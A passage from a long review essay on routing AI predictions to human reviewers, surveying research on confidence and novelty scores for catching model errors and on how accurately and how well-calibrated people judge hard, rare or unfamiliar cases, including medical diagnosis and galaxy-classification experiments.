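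Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, reached a similar result on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs. None of the advanced scores they tested consistently beat softmax confidence at finding errors on images like those the model was trained on.

They also showed why better calibration does not always help. They simulated two models with identical answers, one with well-calibrated probabilities and one that compressed every probability into the range from 90% to 100%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second. Both had an AUROC of 0.82, because compressing the probabilities did not change their order. A router that sends the tenth of cases with the lowest confidence to review would choose the same cases from either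 model.

#### What later studies changed

Both benchmarks are several years old, and the main measure in one of them, the area under the risk-coverage curve, has drawn criticism. Traub, Bungert, Lüth, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that it gives too much weight to high-confidence errors. This happens in the ten-case example, where the second and third scores have the same AUROC but the third has twice the area. Its top-ranked case is wrong, so the error rate is 100% when the model keeps one case and 50% when it keeps two.

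Traub and colleagues divide the number of remaining errors by the number of all cases, not just the cases kept. Averaged over the ten coverage levels, this gives 11% for both scores. In a comparison of 13 scores on six datasets, their measure substantially changed the rankings on five. The exact order of methods in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark is therefore less reliable. The broader finding has more support, since Bernhardt and colleagues used AUROC, which does not have this flaw. An organisation that can review a tenth of its cases should still look at the error rate at 90% coverage, because any average over the whole curve includes coverage levels it will never use.

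Larger comparisons have not produced a clear winner either. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, tested 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables. An ensemble (here, several separately trained networks with their softmax confidences averaged) always had the best average rank, but at every coverage level at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still describes single-run confidence scores as the baselines to beat, and cites a benchmark of medical images under shift in which no score was best throughout.

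Liang and colleagues mixed photographs of familiar classes with photographs of new ones, then kept fewer and fewer of them, always those with the highest scores. For most scores, including softmax confidence, the error rate fell at first but eventually rose almost to its level with no filtering, because some of the very highest scores belonged to wrong answers. This weakness matters most to anyone who automates only the most confident cases.

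A simpler score, the gap between the model's two largest raw numbers before the softmax, held up better. Suppose the top answer for one image leads a single serious rival by 2, and the top answer for another leads nine equal rivals by 3.5. Softmax gives them confidences of 88% and 79%. If all the raw numbers double, the confidences become 98.2% and 99.2%, so their order reverses although neither answer has changed. The gaps become 4 and 7, so their order stays the same.

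### Why unfamiliar inputs escape both scores

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment of this kind will make an ordinary classifier reliably detect new kinds of input. A new kind of input can occur without producing unusual features or making the model uncertain which of its known labels applies.

Their clearest example is a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to pick out photographs of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two were similar. Novelty routing is supposed to catch cases like this, because the network gives every dog a wrong label.

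A three-class network is easy to criticize, so Li and colleagues also tested models trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a simple classifier, the "oracle", on the models' features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no deployed system has. If the oracle could not separate the two, the features lacked the information needed, and no distance formula could recover it. On the harder datasets, the oracle's AUROC stayed more than five points below perfect, even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data.

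Real novelty scores did worse than the oracle, largely because irrelevant features obscured the useful ones. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the features that worked best for detecting one unfamiliar dataset made it harder to detect others, so a hospital would have to know what kind of unfamiliar data to expect before it could choose the right features.

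Uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar, for two reasons. First, a model can be rightly uncertain about familiar photographs that contain several objects. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to distinguish these from unfamiliar photographs, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Second, a model can be confident about unfamiliar inputs. Across 14 image models, uncertainty thresholds that kept 95% of the familiar images also kept, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

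The same happened with text. Li and colleagues took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and gave it sentence pairs from two other datasets. At the 95% threshold, it kept more than nine in ten of the new pairs. One of the datasets, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have correctly labelled many of the SNLI pairs it kept.

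#### Repairs that helped only in places

One popular fix is to add an "anything else" class and train it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another fix trains the model to give low confidence on a large set of outside images. This improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by over 10% on known classes that looked different, which would leave a router with more errors to find.

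Measures of ignorance should rise far from the training data, but their detection got worse as the model received more data of a familiar kind. The extra data reduced uncertainty about the model's parameters, which lowered the measured ignorance even though unfamiliar inputs could still occur.

### Better novelty detection can find fewer errors

Confusing ambiguous cases with unfamiliar ones may do little harm in a router, though it is a fault in a novelty detector. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that rejecting familiar images the model gets wrong, along with unfamiliar ones, does no harm. They measured how well each score separates familiar images the model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and from unfamiliar images. The figures are AUROCs for a network trained to recognize 200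 classes, and the last column is an average over nine unfamiliar datasets.

| Score | Right answers vs familiar errors | Right answers vs unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Energy (a smoothed maximum of the raw numbers) | 0.821 | 0.921 |
| ViM (raw numbers plus unusual features) | 0.806 | 0.923 |

Compared with confidence, the two novelty scores are about one point better at detecting unfamiliar images and eight to ten points worse at detecting the model's ordinary mistakes. In one comparison, Energy separated right answers from unfamiliar images no better than confidence did. It did better on the usual novelty test only because it gave errors on familiar images scores closer to those of right answers.

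Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. By the figures in the table, ViM beats confidence on a weighted average only when unfamiliar images outnumber errors on familiar images by about seven to one. The network gets 19% of familiar images wrong, or 190 in every 1,000, so there would have to be nearly 1,400 unfamiliar images for every 1,000 familiar ones, a mix that few deployed systems face. A more accurate model makes fewer errors on familiar images, so ViM would overtake confidence at a lower proportion of unfamiliar ones.

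Xia and Bouganis instead keep confidence as the main score and let a feature-based score intervene only when it is extreme. Their method, SIRC, ranks cases by

(1 − confidence) × (1 + exp(−(s − a) ÷ d))

Here s is a feature-based score that is lower for unfamiliar inputs, d is its standard deviation on familiar data, and a is three standard deviations below the score's average on that data. For an ordinary input the multiplier is 1.05, so a doubt of 2% becomes 2.1%. At three standard deviations below average the doubt doubles to 4%, and at five it reaches about 17%. SIRC lost less than 0.2 AUROC points on familiar errors, and one version raised the average for unfamiliar images to 0.934. SIRC resembles the combined cost rule from the theory of rejection, but it doesn't need an estimate of how likely unfamiliar inputs are.

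A rule based only on confidence needs help catching unfamiliar inputs. Pugnana and colleagues tested their methods on images made of random pixels, and no method rejected all of them on all 20 image datasets. With the threshold set to keep 99% of ordinary images, the confidence-averaging ensemble accepted about 70% of the random ones, and an ensemble that measured uncertainty from its networks' combined outputs accepted 46%. Random pixels are an extreme test, and a simple check on the input file might catch them. But a rule that accepts noise offers little assurance that it would flag a scan from an unfamiliar machine.

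The same study also found that, on seven datasets where one class was rare, most methods rejected that class disproportionately. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods left the rare class with less than half its normal share among the cases they kept. Reviewers would then see the rare class far more often than it occurs in the population.

### When a stricter threshold makes things worse

In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves the exact condition under which raising the confidence threshold never makes automated answers less accurate. For any two thresholds, the cases between them must be no more accurate on average than the cases above the higher one. A band of cases that breaks this condition is called an inversion zone.

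Suppose a model has 100 low-confidence answers that are 60% right, 100 medium ones that are 90% right, and 100 high ones that are 80% right. Sending the low group to review raises the accuracy of the remaining answers from 77% to 85%. Sending the medium group as well lowers it to 80%. Doku says the value of the short proof lies in the check it suggests, which is to sort past answers into confidence bands and look for a band that is more accurate than those above it.

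Whether the condition holds seems to depend on why the model errs. Doku distinguishes two causes of error, a shortage of data and a change in the world, and tests both on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The score is the number of earlier ratings for the film or viewer. This is a crude measure of novelty, since a low count means the model has little data on that film or viewer. The table shows the model's typical error in stars (the root mean square error) after removing its least trusted predictions.

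| Test and score | None removed | 10% removed | 25% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New viewers, rating counts | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| Later ratings, rating counts | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings, time since last ratings and their pace | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Later ratings, disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

For new viewers, each additional removal lowered the error. For later ratings, removing a quarter of the predictions by rating count left a larger error than removing none, since a viewer with hundreds of old ratings looks familiar even if their taste has changed. Resetting the thresholds on recent data did not help, because the ranking itself was wrong. Disagreement among models worked best, although its error curve also rose slightly at one point.

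Doku also labelled the worst 5% of its training errors as exceptions and trained a classifier to recognise them. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.71 on the training data to 0.62 on later ratings, and to about 0.61 for new viewers and new films. Errors large enough to count as exceptions had meanwhile become about three times as common. Yet when Doku ranked later predictions, a similar model that predicted large errors did better than rating counts, cutting the typical error from 1.027 to 1.016. Learned error predictors lose much of their accuracy when conditions change, but they may still be better than a score that measures the wrong thing.

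The evidence on a changed world is thin because it comes mainly from one split of one film dataset and shows differences of a few hundredths of a star. The result for sparse data has broader support, with steady gains in shopping data and in 10,000 hospital admissions. In the hospital data, accuracy at assigning patients to care pathways rose from 35% with no threshold to 98.6% at the strictest threshold, where the model handled less than 1% of the cases.

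### Language models

The test is harder to set up for large language models. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to turn the probabilities of a sequence of words into a score for deciding when to abstain, and that small changes to a prompt can outweigh the effects under study. The recent tests use models of at most 30 billion parameters, so their exact figures may not hold for the strongest systems.

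A text model's confidence can become much less reliable at finding its errors when the source of the text changes. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that pick out names in financial documents. The softmax confidence of an encoder, a model that labels the words of a text, had an AUROC of 0.922 on familiar documents but only 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. A small generative model's confidence in the names it wrote had a lower AUROC on familiar documents, at 0.801, but a higher one on news (0.690) and tweets (0.721).

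Asking a model the same question several times and counting how often its answers agree gave better-calibrated scores. But on both kinds of new text, accuracy dropped in the group with the highest agreement, where it should have been highest.

Scores that resemble novelty can also be unreliable for text. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that the likelihood a model assigns to words mainly reflects how familiar the language is, and is a poor guide to whether the model can solve the problem. A hard sum can therefore look ordinary if it is written in plain English. Asking the model to state its confidence did not fix this without special training. One 1.5-billion-parameter model got 14% of a set of maths problems right, with an average gap of 77 points between its stated confidence and its accuracy.

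Training can improve a model's calibration without making its confidence score useful for routing. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on maths problems and tested them on general questions. Its method improved calibration more than most alternatives did, but some alternatives were well calibrated and still weak at predicting which answers were wrong, because they had moved towards giving every answer the average confidence.

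### Matching the score to the error

| Source of the error | Score with the best record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous familiar case | Softmax confidence, preferably averaged over several models | Misses confident errors |
| Known class that looks different | Softmax confidence for images; results vary for text | Can lose most of its power on text from a new source |
| Class missing from the model's list | Confidence combined with a feature-based score | Fails when the new class shares features with a known one |
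| Too few examples of this person or item | Count of earlier examples | Mistakes old data for relevant data |
| A changed world | Disagreement among models, or how recent the data is | Little evidence, and gains are not always steady |

Confidence is the better default when most errors come from familiar cases, and a novelty score can supplement it by flagging extreme inputs. Using a novelty score alone makes sense mainly when new classes are common and the model rarely errs on the old ones. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) also treats detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as complementary, and evaluates them together.

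No score in these studies reliably finds a confident error on an input whose features look ordinary. An organisation can have people check a small random sample of the answers that the router would not otherwise send to review, to estimate how many such errors it has and to see whether its most confident answers contain an inversion.

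## Experiments on people judging difficult and unfamiliar cases

The premise of novelty routing is that people are more accurate than the model on unusual cases. A common objection is that people judge their own reliability worst on those cases. These are separate claims, and researchers have mostly tested them in separate experiments.

### Confidence falls much less than accuracy

In one experiment, 118 general internists from across the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They received each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and the definitive test. After each stage, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence was 7.2 on the easier cases and still 6.4 on the harder ones.

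Doctors who felt more confident asked for fewer additional tests, which is one way misplaced confidence could lead to a missed diagnosis. The doctors did ask for more reference material on the harder cases, so they were at least partly aware of the difficulty.

Two experiments with trainees showed a similar pattern. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023), Dutch interns chose among five possible answers for each of a set of chest X-rays. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019), Brazilian final-year students viewed 12 photographs of skin conditions. The table treats a rating of 7 out of 10 as 70% confidence, although people who choose 7 may not mean exactly that.

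| People and cases | Easier cases: accuracy | Easier cases: confidence | Harder cases: accuracy | Harder cases: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 internists, written cases | 55% | 72% | 6% | 64% |
| 116 interns, chest X-rays | 65% | 63% | 40% | 54% |
| 61 students, skin photographs | 69% | 68% | 20% | 56% |

Both groups of trainees were well calibrated on the easier cases. All three groups were overconfident on the harder cases, by 14 to 58 percentage points.

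Staal and colleagues also compared each intern's average confidence with their accuracy. A straight-line relationship between the two accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy among interns on easy X-rays (R² = 0.18) and 2% on difficult ones (R² = 0.02). An intern's confidence relative to other interns was therefore a weak guide to who was more accurate on easy X-rays, and almost no guide on difficult ones.

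The R² of 0.02 is weak evidence because the test included only two difficult X-rays. An intern's accuracy on them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and such a coarse measure would keep R² low even if the interns knew their own limits well. R² also compares interns with one another, whereas a workflow that asks for a second opinion whenever the reviewer feels unsure depends on each reviewer feeling less sure about the cases they get wrong.

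#### Feedback and reflection

Before the test, the interns had practised on 20 other X-rays. Staal and colleagues randomly assigned them to receive no feedback, to learn whether each answer was right, or to see the correct diagnosis with an explanation. On ten new X-rays, the three groups got 49%, 65% and 68% right, respectively. On the easy X-rays, R² was 0.06 with no feedback, 0.11 when interns had learned whether they were right, and 0.22 when they had seen explanations. On the difficult ones, it was between 0.01 and 0.02 in all three groups. The researchers could not tell whether the interns had become better judges of themselves or just better at reading X-rays.

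Costa Filho and colleagues tested whether a second, slower look would help. Their students had 30 seconds to diagnose each photograph. One group then spent three and a half minutes listing the evidence for and against their diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other looked for medical terms in a word puzzle. The reflection group ended with 50% of diagnoses correct, compared with 38% for the puzzle group, but about half of that difference was there before the reflection began. The reflection group's accuracy rose by 3.8 points, while the puzzle group's fell by 2.1.

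Reflection did not significantly change the students' confidence or their calibration. On the harder photographs, those who had reflected were right only 23% of the time but were 59% confident. Reflection could still make reviews more useful by lowering reviewers' error rate, but each review takes several times as long.

### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Critics have objected that part of the effect is a statistical artefact, and such an artefact can arise in at least three ways.

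Sorting people by test score can make them look miscalibrated when they aren't. If every intern had a 60% chance of reading any X-ray correctly and reported 60% confidence, all of them would be perfectly calibrated. But on a test of ten X-rays, about one in six would score 8 or more by luck and look underconfident, and about one in six would score 4 or less and look overconfident. Staal and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the quarters of their participants with the highest and lowest test scores. Luck doesn't fully explain their result, because the best quarter also reported more confidence than the worst (6.8 against 5.4).

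The same thing happens when researchers sort cases. Costa Filho and colleagues classed as difficult the six photographs that their students had most often got wrong. If all 12 had been equally hard, chance alone would have made the "difficult" half look about 5 points harder than it was. They measured 36 points of overconfidence on that half, so sorting explains only a small part of it. Sorting explains none of the internists' result, because those researchers used cases whose difficulty earlier work had established.

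The rating scale can also produce the effect, because people tend to drift towards the middle of a scale, as Staal and colleagues point out about their own data. An internist who ticked 5 for every case would have looked 44 points overconfident on the harder cases and 5 points underconfident on the easier ones. That could account for much of the 58-point gap, though the real ratings were above the middle for both kinds of case. The cause hardly matters to an organisation that wants to use reviewers' confidence, because nearly constant ratings don't help it identify which cases need a second opinion.

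The way researchers choose cases can make a well-calibrated person look overconfident. Suppose 100 patients have the same symptoms, and 90 have a common disease while 10 have a rare one. A doctor who diagnoses the common disease every time, with 90% confidence, is perfectly calibrated. If a researcher then builds a set of "difficult cases" from the 10 patients with the rare disease, the doctor gets all 10 wrong with 90% confidence and looks severely overconfident.

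A router can't select cases this way because it doesn't have the correct answers. Reviewers could therefore be much better calibrated on a novelty queue than on a researcher's set of hard cases. But they could be just as poorly calibrated if strange inputs mislead both people and models. We can't tell which is true from the experiments on hard cases.

### Hard, rare and new

These experiments cannot settle the question, partly because a hard case is not necessarily rare or new. A faint shadow on an ordinary mammogram is hard to judge, but radiologists see such shadows every week. A rare disease with one unmistakable sign is easy to diagnose for anyone who has learned the sign. An X-ray of a badly broken arm, taken on an unfamiliar machine, may be new to the model but easy for a doctor to read.

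The interns' X-rays showed a collapsed lung, a tumour, fluid around the lung or another standard finding, or nothing abnormal. An X-ray counted as difficult if one of three experts had got it wrong. The students' photographs counted as difficult if the students did badly on them. None of the three experiments involved a model, so none varied how familiar a case was to one. They are evidence about novelty routing only to the extent that cases unfamiliar to the model are also hard for people, which has to be measured separately.

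### Young defendants and short biographies

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) directly measured how people perform on cases unlike the model's training data. They expected people to do better relative to the model on such cases. They argued that earlier experiments had been unfair to people because the test cases came from the same population as the training data, which suited the model.

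The experiments used three tasks. In two of them, participants saw seven facts about a defendant, such as age, race and earlier arrests or crimes. With the ICPSR dataset, they predicted whether the defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, and with COMPAS, whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, BIOS, participants read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

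To create unfamiliar cases, Liu and colleagues left part of each dataset out of training. The models for defendants were trained only on people aged at least 25 (ICPSR) or 26 (COMPAS), so younger defendants were new to them. The model for biographies was trained only on texts of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were new to it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from people alone and from models alone.

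| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms of release (ICPSR) | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession (BIOS) | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

The AI's lead over people shrank on unfamiliar cases in every task, so the premise was partly right. With defendants, it shrank only because the AI's accuracy fell more. People lost about 5 points on the younger defendants, while the models lost 13 and 9. People became more accurate only on the short biographies.

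Sending a case to a person reduces errors only if the person is more accurate than the AI. On unfamiliar cases, the participants' advantage was 0.9 percentage points in ICPSR, −1.6 in COMPAS and −8.2 in BIOS. Sending them a thousand young defendants would have avoided about nine errors in ICPSR and added 16 in COMPAS, and sending them a thousand short biographies would have added 82 in BIOS. An organisation that had to send a fixed number of cases to people would do least damage by choosing the unfamiliar ones, but one that could decide how many to send would send almost none.

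Liu and colleagues also tested people who had help from the AI. Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups. One group had no help, and the others saw different combinations of AI predictions and explanations during training and, in some groups, during the test. On familiar cases, all six groups did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. All six also did worse than the AI on unfamiliar biographies. On unfamiliar defendants, four groups in ICPSR and one in COMPAS did better than the AI, but by margins too small to distinguish from chance.

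Teams of people and AI sometimes beat the AI alone, as in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that Liu and colleagues cite. The teams did better at judging whether beer reviews were positive and at answering questions from a law-school entrance test. People alone had been nearly as accurate as the AI on both tasks, within about 2 and 7 percentage points respectively. They were also nearly as accurate on the defendants' data, but the teams didn't reliably beat the AI there, so similar accuracy isn't enough to ensure that a team does better.

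When judging defendants, participants agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, but this did not hold for biographies. Explanations that let participants change a fact and see how the prediction changed made the AI seem more useful to them but did not make them more accurate. In the defendant tasks, participants who had these explanations were more likely to fixate on age and race.

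Liu and colleagues chose the age and length cut-offs to make the AI's accuracy drop as much as possible, and then picked the one of five random samples with the biggest drop, which favored the premise. Their use of online crowd workers as participants worked against it. A judge or pretrial officer who has dealt with hundreds of 20-year-olds might know things about them that a crowd worker doesn't, although a list of seven facts leaves little room to use that knowledge.

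The models were linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each fact or word, and they are now outdated. A current language model would probably identify professions from short biographies much more accurately. But the experiments still show that people can greatly narrow a model's lead on unfamiliar cases without becoming more accurate than the model.

### Rare findings on chest X-rays

The premise has a more specific version in radiology, which economists have called the long-tail hypothesis. Many diseases are rare individually but together affect a large share of patients, and people can learn to recognise a disease from a few examples, while an algorithm needs thousands. Agarwal, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* with 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a Stanford hospital without AI help and gave a probability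 for each of 79 findings.

The researchers compared the radiologists with two algorithms. CheXpert had learned 12 findings from labelled X-rays. CheXzero had learned from X-rays paired with their radiology reports, so it could score any finding a user described in words. The researchers measured concordance, the share of X-ray pairs that a radiologist or algorithm ranks in the same order as a panel of chest specialists. Random guessing gives 0.5.

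| Reader | Findings covered | Average concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 79 | 0.58 |
| CheXzero | 79 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert | 12 | 0.72 |

CheXpert did significantly worse on its rarest findings, as the hypothesis predicts. It also covers only 12 findings, which made up less than 60% of the positive findings in the sample. When Agarwal and colleagues counted it as guessing on the other 67 findings, its average dropped below 0.54, which was lower than the radiologists' average. So when a model has a short fixed list of classes, people do add most on the classes outside that list.

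CheXzero, by contrast, outperformed the radiologists at every level of frequency among the findings that both algorithms covered, including findings present in fewer than 2% of cases. The radiologists did slightly worse on rarer findings. CheXzero had also trained on X-rays from another source, so the Stanford images were somewhat new to it.

This doesn't prove that CheXzero would make better decisions. Concordance measures how well cases are ranked, and someone would still have to decide how high a score should trigger treatment, which is difficult for a disease that almost nobody has. For 45 of the 79 findings, the specialists judged no X-ray in the sample more likely than not to show the finding. The scoring may also understate radiologists' performance because it counts ties as half right. A radiologist who writes 0% for a rare disease on many X-rays produces many ties, while an algorithm's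 scores seldom tie. Agarwal and colleagues note that some of their conclusions change under a different measure, though they consider that measure misleading for rare diseases.

The comparison between the two algorithms is more reliable than the comparison with people. The same disease can be novel for one model but not for another, depending on how each was trained. If applied to CheXzero, a novelty rule that made sense for CheXpert might send reviewers cases on which CheXzero is more accurate than they are.

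### Very hard cases and current models

Language models are trained on text about far more diseases than any doctor has treated. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians.

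*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, built from 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published for teaching between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific request. If the published case doesn't mention a test that was ordered, this model makes up a plausible result, because a missing result could be a clue. Another model accepts the diagnosis if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one.

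MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for inconsistencies.

The doctors came closer to the AI's accuracy on the ordinary cases than on the hardest ones, the opposite of what would be expected if the premise were true of this system. The AI led by 33 points on emergency cases and by 47 points on the very hard ones. Its accuracy was about the same on both, while the doctors' was 11 points lower on the very hard cases. A rule that sent the hardest hundred cases to these doctors, and let them decide alone, would produce 64 errors, compared with 17 if the AI decided them.

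#### Were the cases new to the model?

A published case that is hard for every doctor may still be familiar to a model if the article was in its training data. In 2025 Nori and colleagues checked for this by setting aside the 56 most recent cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the rest, so memorization of the articles probably explained little of its success at the time.

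Newer models may have seen all 304 cases. The notes to a podcast by the economist Deming, for example, give GPT-5.5's knowledge cutoff as 1 December 2025. But if MAI-DxO did only as well as the doctors on cases it didn't remember, it would have needed to remember about 73% of the cases to reach 83%. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's much older o1 model outperformed physicians on several kinds of diagnostic problem, including real emergency cases. Memory is less likely to explain the results on the emergency cases, since hospital records are less likely than journal articles to be in training data.

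Even a case that appeared after training is new only in a limited sense, because the disease is usually in textbooks and the findings arrive as text, the form a language model handles best. The test is strong evidence that rarity and difficulty no longer favour a generalist over the best models. It provides almost no evidence about stranger kinds of input, such as an image from an unknown machine, a disease that nobody has described, or results from a hospital that records them in an odd way, because it includes nothing like them.

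#### Which doctors, and which cases

The comparison doctors were generalists. In the 2025 version, 17 of the 21 worked in primary care and four in hospitals. They had a median of 12 years' experience, and the best got 41% right. They could not look anything up, because the answers are online. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report on the new study, gives 22% for doctors without references, so textbooks and internet searches added 14 points. The report also cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or whole teams handle such cases in real hospitals. Nori and colleagues had made the same point about their own test. A router that can reach the right specialist may still find a reviewer who is better than the AI, but it must first identify the right specialty, which is part of what makes these cases difficult.

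Averages also don't show which cases the doctors and the AI each got right. For every hundred very hard cases, the doctors got 36 right and the AI got 17 wrong. If the AI also solved all 36 of the cases the doctors got right, review could only do harm. If those 36 included all 17 of the AI's failures, a perfect router could remove every error. The real overlap must lie somewhere between, and it determines how much selective review could improve accuracy, even when the AI is far better overall.

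The journal cases can't show how often the system would raise a false alarm, because every patient in them was ill. According to 박, Microsoft has begun a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on real patients in emergency and hospital care, where most complaints are ordinary and some will be unlike anything in the journals.

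## Experiments on how the routing rule changes the reviewer

A reviewer's answer to one case depends partly on the other cases in the queue, which the routing rule also determines. The formula for reviewer advantage doesn't account for this, because it assigns a fixed human error rate to each type of case. If an organisation measures its reviewers on one mix of cases and then changes the rule, the old error rates may no longer apply.

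In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied how routing changes the mix of cases and how that mix changes people's answers.

### How a rare class fills the queue

One experiment compared three routing rules on chest X-rays, using training data in which only 3.21% of the images showed a collapsed lung, the rare class. The first rule sends a person the cases where the model's softmax confidence is lowest. The second compares the model's confidence with an estimate of how likely a person is to be right, and the third trains the model and the router together. When each rule sent about a tenth of all X-rays to a person, the confidence rule sent 48.3% of those showing a collapsed lung, the comparison rule 46% and the jointly trained rule 38.1%.

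Suppose 321 of 10,000 new X-rays (3.21%) show a collapsed lung. The confidence rule would put about 155 of those 321 in a queue of 1,000, so reviewers would see the condition in about 15.5% of their cases instead of 3.2%.

Queues became lopsided when a class was scarce in training but common in use, which is close to one kind of novelty. Pesenti and colleagues created this situation by removing examples of one class from the training data. In a set of galaxy photographs, that class's share of the queue rose from 53% to 91% under the confidence rule, from 51% to 90% under the jointly trained rule, and from 46% to 67% under the comparison rule. In a set of tweets, its share reached about 90% or more under all three rules.

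### Sorting galaxies from unbalanced queues

To test how such a queue affects reviewers, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 online participants to classify 150 galaxy images each as "smooth" or "non-smooth", where non-smooth meant having spiral arms, a bar or some other structure. The jointly trained rule had deferred all of these images, and participants knew that a model had passed them on. They did not know the proportions of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, and they got no feedback on whether their answers were right.

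Each person got one of three queues at random. The figures marked "about" follow from the published averages by arithmetic.

| Queue | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy | Share of answers that were "smooth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% | about 57% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% | about 47% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% | about 40% |

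People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy made up most of their queue. Within each kind, all the differences from the balanced queue were statistically significant except the one between 72% and 79%. Overall accuracy was nine or ten percentage points lower in the unbalanced queues, although answering "smooth" to every image in the first queue would have scored 90%.

Participants told galaxies apart about equally well in the three queues, with accuracy of 74%, 75% and 72% when both kinds count equally. But the amount of evidence they wanted before calling a galaxy smooth differed between the queues. If they had applied the standard used in the balanced queue, they would have called about 67% of the first queue smooth and about 27% of the third. Their actual answers were closer to half and half, as if they expected equal numbers of each kind.

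Pesenti and colleagues suggest that this is the test-taker's effect, in which students who have answered "B" to several multiple-choice questions in a row start to doubt themselves and change correct answers. Their evidence is that, in the unbalanced queues, participants who switched from one answer to the other were less likely to be right after a longer streak of identical answers.

That evidence is weak, because switches after long streaks would be less accurate even if people ignored their earlier answers. In the 90% smooth queue, the longest streaks are mostly of "smooth" answers, so the switch that ends one is usually to "non-smooth". By the figures in the table, "non-smooth" answers in that queue were right about 20% of the time and "smooth" answers about 98%. The drift towards equal shares is a better reason to suspect a mistaken expectation.

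The lay task probably encouraged participants to expect an even split, because they had seen six examples of each kind and had two buttons to choose from. A radiologist knows from years of work that cancer is rare, so the result may apply best to new reviewers, or to experienced ones whose queue has just changed without their knowing it. Accuracy did not improve over the 150 images, so practice without feedback did not correct the problem.

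### Rare targets and missed cancers

Research on visual search has mostly found the opposite error, called the prevalence effect, in which people miss things that seldom appear. In the first laboratory test, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

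Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, so half the cases they saw were cancers.

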